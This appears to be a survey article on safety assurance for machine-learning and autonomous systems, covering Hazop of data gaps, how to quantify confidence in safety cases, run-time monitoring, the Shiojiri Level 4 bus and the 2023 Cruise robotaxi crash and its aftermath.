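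The training data came from real patients in Bradford and had more than 42,000 rows and over 14,000 kinds of clinical record. Typically, more than half the values for each kind were missing. The team kept the 20 most frequent kinds related to diabetes and filled the gaps with bag imputation, which uses machine learning to predict each missing value from the others. They then trained the predictor and ranked the 20 kinds by their influence on its output, with body mass index (BMI) first.

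The team then applied Hazop to the flow of data into training. In Hazop, a method from the chemical industry, engineers use standard guidewords to think of ways something could go wrong.

| Guideword | Gap in the data | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | An ethnic group is absent | Poor predictions for people who may have a higher genetic risk |
| Part of | Some BMI values are missing | Filled-in values distort predictions for people with very high or low BMI |
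| More | Too many patients have a high BMI | Less accurate predictions for people with a low BMI |
| Early | BMI had changed by the time of diagnosis | The predictor underestimates the risk |

All six rows of the published extract list the clinician's conversation with the patient as a safeguard. Four also rely on an expert reviewing the database by hand, which the team admits would be difficult for a database this large. Another proposed safeguard is to show the clinician similar patients from the training data, but confidentiality rules prevent the use of raw records.

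The paper doesn't measure the effect of data gaps, although that is its subject. It gives no accuracy figures and doesn't compare the predictor with and without imputation, so it shows how a team can look for dangerous gaps but not how much harm they do. The team chose the 20 kinds of record before the safety analysis, largely by how often they appeared, so a rare but important warning sign could have been dropped before anyone considered it. Imputation can also hide a warning by replacing a missing value with an ordinary-looking number. The team's clinical expert pointed out that a value may be missing because the patient skipped an appointment through illness.

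Machine learning can also introduce faults into a vehicle when it is used to write the vehicle's software. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), from Volvo Cars and two universities in Gothenburg, studied the use of language models to write code for driver assistance and automated driving. The output is ordinary source code, so the usual reviews and tests apply, but a language model can produce code much faster than people can check it.

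Nouri and colleagues therefore built an evaluation pipeline that runs basic checks on generated code to reduce the reviewers' work. They used it to compare six models: CodeLlama, CodeGemma, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-Coder, Mistral and one from the GPT family. Newer models have overtaken all six, so any ranking among them is out of date, but engineers can run the same kind of pipeline on a newer model. A pass applies only to the code that was checked, because language models are partly random and may produce different code for the same request. Basic checks also can't catch a mistake in the requirements if the code follows them correctly.

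### Confidence in a whole argument

A safety case may rest on a robustness proof, a test count and an expert's opinion of the data, and a regulator has to decide whether together they are enough. Since the 1990s, engineers have tried to calculate an overall figure for confidence in such a case. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve of these techniques for NASA and found that nine produced implausible results. Only two came with any empirical assessment, while most proposers had offered an example in which the answer looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway worry that decision-makers will trust a calculated number because it looks rigorous.

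Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby defended the use of calculation in a 2026 main-track session on quantitative methods, according to SafeComp. Their technical report, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, sets out a method at length for Assurance 2.0, their approach to safety cases. Reviewers first check that the logic is sound, then search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. They assign each claim a probability, which expresses how strongly they believe it, only after dealing with the defeaters.

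The calculation depends on how the sub-claims support the main claim. Bloomfield and Rushby take three sub-claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, and all must hold | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| Independent, and all must hold | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Average | 85% |
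| Each removes the same doubts as the others | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each independently removes doubts about the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three judgements can give anything from 55% to 99.7%. This is a reason to write the relationship down, which GSN doesn't require. It also means someone who wants a high number can get one by describing the evidence as independent.

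Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this with a separate claim, the sideclaim, that the chosen relationship holds, and they multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined figure is 99.5%. With 90% confidence in the sideclaim, it drops to 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding good evidence has reduced confidence. Multiplying assumes that no confidence remains if the sideclaim is false. But if the two methods overlap completely, their own "take the highest" rule still gives 95%. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The published method is cautious here, but it gives the kind of odd result that Graydon and Holloway complained about.

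Bloomfield and Rushby reply to several of the NASA counterexamples. In one, 19 strong sub-claims keep an argument's average high despite a very weak twentieth. They answer that the weak sub-claim would have failed the logical check, so nobody would have calculated the average. In another, two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten pieces, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, since each piece of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. Their own formula provides a better answer, because it lets reviewers weight each sub-claim by its share of the risk. If the ten pieces together keep half the weight, the result stays at 72.5%.

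The defence therefore depends largely on the logical check, which has no clear threshold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. They put confidence at 48% for detecting an attack, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for taking the system offline. Bloomfield and Rushby rework this example and confirm an overall figure of 21.8%, because each step depends on the one before. They don't ask whether reviewers could have accepted a 48% sub-claim as true.

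Bloomfield and Rushby's more modest uses for the numbers are easier to defend. In one invented example, they model how a flawed test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test has passed, affects the evidence from software testing. An incorrect system has a 33% chance of passing, which falls to 13% if the developers first make sure that the specification is testable. Bloomfield and Rushby say they took the input probabilities "from the air", but the comparison still shows where extra work might help. A team could use the same method for a pedestrian detector to compare the value of more fog pictures with that of a second check on the labels.

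Whether such a number should be used to approve a system is a separate question. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies showing that the figures deserve trust, but Bloomfield and Rushby offer derivations and worked examples instead. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a 2025 study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber in which practitioners expressed doubts about reducing a nuanced judgement to a number. In a SAFECOMP 2026 position paper, Diemert and Weber nevertheless called quantitative confidence "an essential ingredient for dynamic assurance", the practice of keeping a safety case up to date with data from the system in operation.

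## Evidence from field trials, operation and an accident

Dynamic assurance only works if someone decides in advance which data would count against the safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive these data from the safety argument itself. They go through a finished safety case and ask what could happen in service to make each claim false. They add each answer to the GSN diagram as a challenge, with a dotted arrow to the claim and a note of the observation that would confirm the challenge. The challenges are hypothetical before launch, but if one of these observations is made later, part of the safety case no longer holds, so someone has to monitor for them.

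### From a claim to a monitor

The example is a self-driving car whose object detector has to meet a safety requirement. The safety case cites test results to support the claim that it does. The obvious challenge to this claim is that the detector may perform worse on the road than the requirement allows. To check, the operator counts missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the whole fleet. The trigger is a rate more than 10% above the test rate. The detector beat its requirement comfortably in testing, so a 10% rise is an early warning and not yet a breach.

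Other challenges lead to very different monitors, and some of them are paperwork.

| Challenge to the safety case | What the operator monitors | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The car meets conditions that the tests didn't cover | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test images |
| Someone has changed the car's hardware | Modification reports | Any notice of a modification |
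| The camera is out of adjustment | Calibration records | More than six months since the last calibration |
| The detector's software has changed | Version number | An unapproved version is running |
| The lidar, a laser distance sensor, has failed | Lidar health | No output to the detector |

The 10% trigger needs far more than 1,000 miles of data. If the tests predict 10 misses per 1,000 miles and nothing has changed, about 30% of 1,000-mile stretches would still have 12 or more misses by chance and set off the trigger. Over 100,000 miles, with 1,000 misses expected, a false alarm would happen about once in a thousand times.

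Missed detections are even harder to count, because a detector that overlooks a pedestrian records nothing. An operator could compare the camera data with the lidar data, or search recordings for people the car detected too late. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy say each monitor needs such a mechanism but don't develop one for this case.

When a trigger goes off, the operator has to work out which claims it affects and then either rebut the challenge or act on it. The operator might argue that other sensors still detect the pedestrians the camera misses, or that the conditions were unusual and unlikely to recur. Otherwise, the operator might lower the speed limit, avoid certain places or ground the fleet, and would add the restriction to the safety case. Responsibility could be split between manufacturers, fleet owners, garages and private owners, possibly in several countries.

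The method is more systematic than monitoring whatever data the car produces, but it relies on engineers to think of the challenges. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate it with simplified examples. They leave trials by independent engineers and observation of the monitors in service to later work.

### A driverless bus in Shiojiri

TIER IV, a Japanese start-up behind the open-source driving software Autoware, has tested automated buses in several towns. Its test route in Shiojiri, Nagano prefecture, was a round trip of about 2 km between the railway station and the city hall. Kodama, Matsuno and colleagues (2024), from Nihon University, TIER IV and two other companies, built a safety case for the Shiojiri bus in *A Case Study of Continuous Assurance Argument for Level 4 Automated Driving*.

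TIER IV had already developed and tested the bus without a safety case, so the team assembled one afterwards from the company's documents and logs. The paper therefore doesn't show how a safety case changes during a trial. The safety case's main claim is that the bus poses no unreasonable risk, which means no more risk than a vehicle driven by a competent and careful person.

The team worked out one manoeuvre in detail, the right turn into the city hall. Japan drives on the left, so the bus has to cross the oncoming lane and then a pavement. The speed limit is 40 km/h, but after surveying real traffic the team assumed that oncoming vehicles travel at up to 60 km/h. The bus pulls away slowly, to 10 km/h, and the team assumed that the other driver starts braking gently a second later. On these assumptions, the bus has to recognise an oncoming vehicle 123.31 m away. For a right turn into private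 land, where the team assumed 48 km/h, the distance is 82.8 m.

The bus needs a longer gap than a typical human driver would accept, partly because it is longer than a car and may not accelerate suddenly. The team also wanted to avoid gaps that are safe only because the oncoming driver brakes in fright. But a bus that is too cautious might never turn, so the team counted late passengers and blocked traffic as losses in its hazard analysis, alongside deaths and injuries. Even this short route has 32 driving scenes, and the turn into the city hall alone combines 43 use cases.

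An operator can monitor the assumption that vehicles don't exceed 60 km/h. Hitachi Industry & Control Solutions supplied a monitoring system for the city hall roof that measures the speed of passing vehicles. A prototype link sends the data to the web tool that holds the GSN diagram, and in the published example the tool has marked the assumption "Fail". This mark does not make the bus wait any longer. Kodama and colleagues don't report how often vehicles exceeded 60 km/h or how anyone responded. Scaling the recognition distance in proportion to speed gives about 144 m for a vehicle at 70 km/h, so a useful response would be to check whether the bus can detect vehicles at that distance.

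The team hoped that the safety case would help the parties involved in automated driving agree on what is safe enough. TIER IV's staff valued seeing the whole argument laid out, but some of the other parties found GSN diagrams hard to understand. The team suggests that experts draw the diagrams and then use generative AI to turn them into plainer forms. Someone would have to check the plainer version, because it could easily omit a condition such as the 60 km/h limit.

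The case study does not measure whether anyone's view changed. Matsuno, Hayashi and Tsuchiya (2025) returned to the subject in the following year's main track with *Consensus Building in Level 4 Automated Driving Field Trials Through Assurance Cases*. Matsuno also gave a talk on how confidence relates to consensus, according to the programme of the *10th International Workshop on Assurance for Software-intensive Systems* (ASSURE 2025). There can be consensus without confidence, for example when a town agrees to a trial that its engineers still doubt.

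In October 2024, TIER IV won Japan's first Level 4 approval for speeds of up to 35 km/h on ordinary roads shared with pedestrians and other traffic, according to Fujii's *Safety Evaluation for Level 4 Autonomous Driving*. Shiojiri ran a bus with an empty driver's seat in January and February 2025, as reported in The Safety Japan's *長野県塩尻市が自動運転の社会実装を目指し、レベル4による自動運転バスを運行* (2025). The vehicle is a 7.19 m electric bus for 23 people, with about 30 sensors and cameras. A regular service began in May 2025 and runs on a route of about 5.5 km every other Friday and Saturday. A driver is aboard and switches between automatic and manual control, so the service can produce evidence only about supervised operation.

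### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi with nobody on board hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. It belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a two-part investigation that Cruise commissioned. The first part, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers the company's conduct towards regulators, and the second is a partly redacted technical analysis. Koopman advises readers to assume that both put Cruise in the best possible light.

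The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

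| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is doing 9 km/h |
| −7.7 | Its software predicts that she will cross its lane, and it keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane; it is doing 22 km/h |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan could meet, but the software doesn't consider a collision between them |
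| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her; the robotaxi is doing 28 km/h |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her and afterwards detects her only now and then |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 m ahead; it is doing 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
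| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h |

According to the technical analysis, the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane. It would have had to decelerate at a little over 5 m/s², which is hard braking but possible. A human driver who needs a second to react would have hit her before braking.

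The comparison looks worse for the robotaxi if it starts from the Nissan's collision, which one of the robotaxi's cameras recorded. At that moment, the robotaxi was still about 23 m from where it hit the woman. A driver who took a second to react and then braked at 5 m/s² would have stopped in about 14 m. The robotaxi held its speed and then gently accelerated.

The robotaxi had sped up earlier because a learned model correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be out of its lane in time. Koopman nevertheless considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's traffic rules, which require drivers to slow down or otherwise protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. By speeding up, the robotaxi also lost time that it would have needed if she had turned back.

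When the car finally braked, its software no longer recognised a pedestrian, but it had detected an unidentified obstacle and sensibly treated it as a possible person. The car's body hid much of the area by the bumper from the lidar, which contributed to the misdiagnosis of the collision as a side impact. One side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

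The robotaxi moved off again because its designers wanted it to clear the road after a collision. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", though the term only means a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash. An error in the car's map also contributed. The car stopped after 6 m because its software reacted to a wheel slipping against the woman's body. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

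The technical analysis found no hardware or software failure. The hazard was of the kind that the SOTIF standard addresses. The unfinished claim that the hospital shuttle stops by itself in fog leaves a similar gap, because the developers would also need to argue that the shuttle can detect when it is safe to move again.

### What Cruise did next

Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still pulling over. They had seen the woman land on the bonnet and could hear the bumps. A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the crash, and the reports contain no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. After 20 minutes, Cruise classed the crash as a minor collision. Contractors at the scene then found blood and skin on the road, and Cruise raised the classification to major about two hours after the crash.

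Cruise had a written plan for such emergencies, but staff set it aside as "too manually intensive" and focused on the media coverage. At 3:45 the next morning, the crisis team received a message that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath. More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew this by the time the company was briefing regulators and journalists.

City officials saw the full video that day and discussed the dragging with Cruise, while journalists saw a version that ended at the impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says Cruise didn't disclose the dragging at their first meeting. The Quinn Emanuel report attributes this partly to a bad internet connection, but also to Cruise's staff not bringing the subject up. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging.

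The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. On 2 November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, the chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and the following month General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

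Koopman thinks Cruise had to shut down its operations mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging, and less because of the crash itself. Quinn Emanuel likewise said Cruise had brought the suspension on itself. That is plausible, but the recall suggests that the cars would have needed a repair even if Cruise had been candid.

Koopman also draws practical lessons. After a collision, a car should locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. It should wait briefly for remote staff, who should call the emergency services at once. Companies should rehearse their emergency plans and stop the fleet after a serious injury.

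A car that waits can obstruct the road, and San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for stranded cars that blocked traffic and emergency crews. But the contractors connected within five seconds, so even a short wait would have given them a chance to keep the car still.

Koopman also judges that Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too early. The dragging is the strongest support for this, because anyone in the car would probably have noticed that it had run somebody over. A safety driver might also have prevented the first impact, depending on how closely they were watching the Nissan.

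The monitoring method from York might not have helped, because a count of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles gives no warning of a rare event the first time it happens. Engineers would have had to write down beforehand that another driver might throw a person into the car's path. Even after the crash, some Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian.

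### Whether a good average is enough

Cruise's chief executive kept the fleet running after the crash, calling it an "extremely rare event" and citing the company's overall safety record. This defence is reasonable if safety means only a low average rate of harm, because one injury barely changes a large fleet's average.

Koopman and William Widen argue in the same 2024 conference volume that safety for autonomous vehicles means more than that. The abstract of *Understanding self-driving vehicle safety*, a 2025 talk at the ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Conference, contains a similar argument. According to the abstract, being safer than a human driver is too simple a test on its own because it ignores negligent driving, breaches of standards, unreasonable risk in particular situations, and the transfer of risk from one group to another.

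IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles* illustrates risk transfer with an example of two companies. Each company's vehicles are involved in 94 deaths over the same period. For Company A, 10 of the people killed were inside its vehicles and 84 were outside. For Company B, 1 was inside and 93 were outside. Buyers might well prefer B, but people on the pavement, who never chose to take part, have reason to prefer A. The total number of deaths does not show this difference.

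The case for a single target is that it is hard to fudge and counts every death equally. An industry publication released by BMW Group takes this approach and aims to show a "positive risk balance" against average human driving. Suppose a third company's vehicles, over the same distance, were involved in 86 deaths, all of people outside the vehicles. If a regulator rejected them for Company A's vehicles because of the deaths outside, two fewer people outside would die, but ten more passengers would. A list of extra considerations doesn't settle such a choice unless somebody also specifies how much weight to give each one.

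The single target is a much weaker guide to what a company should do about a known defect. A car that can drive off with a person underneath it needs fixing even if the fleet's average is excellent, and the company can fix it without giving up the lives the fleet saves elsewhere. The choice of human benchmark also matters, because average human driving includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whereas the Shiojiri bus has to match a competent and careful driver.

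Separate limits for pedestrians and passengers would deal with risk transfer, but showing that a system meets them takes much more driving. If pedestrians make up a fifth of expected deaths, it takes about five times as many failure-free kilometres to show that their death rate is within its own limit as it does to show the same for the total, at the same confidence. A small fleet won't have driven that far, so its developers would have to rely on engineering arguments and close study of individual incidents.
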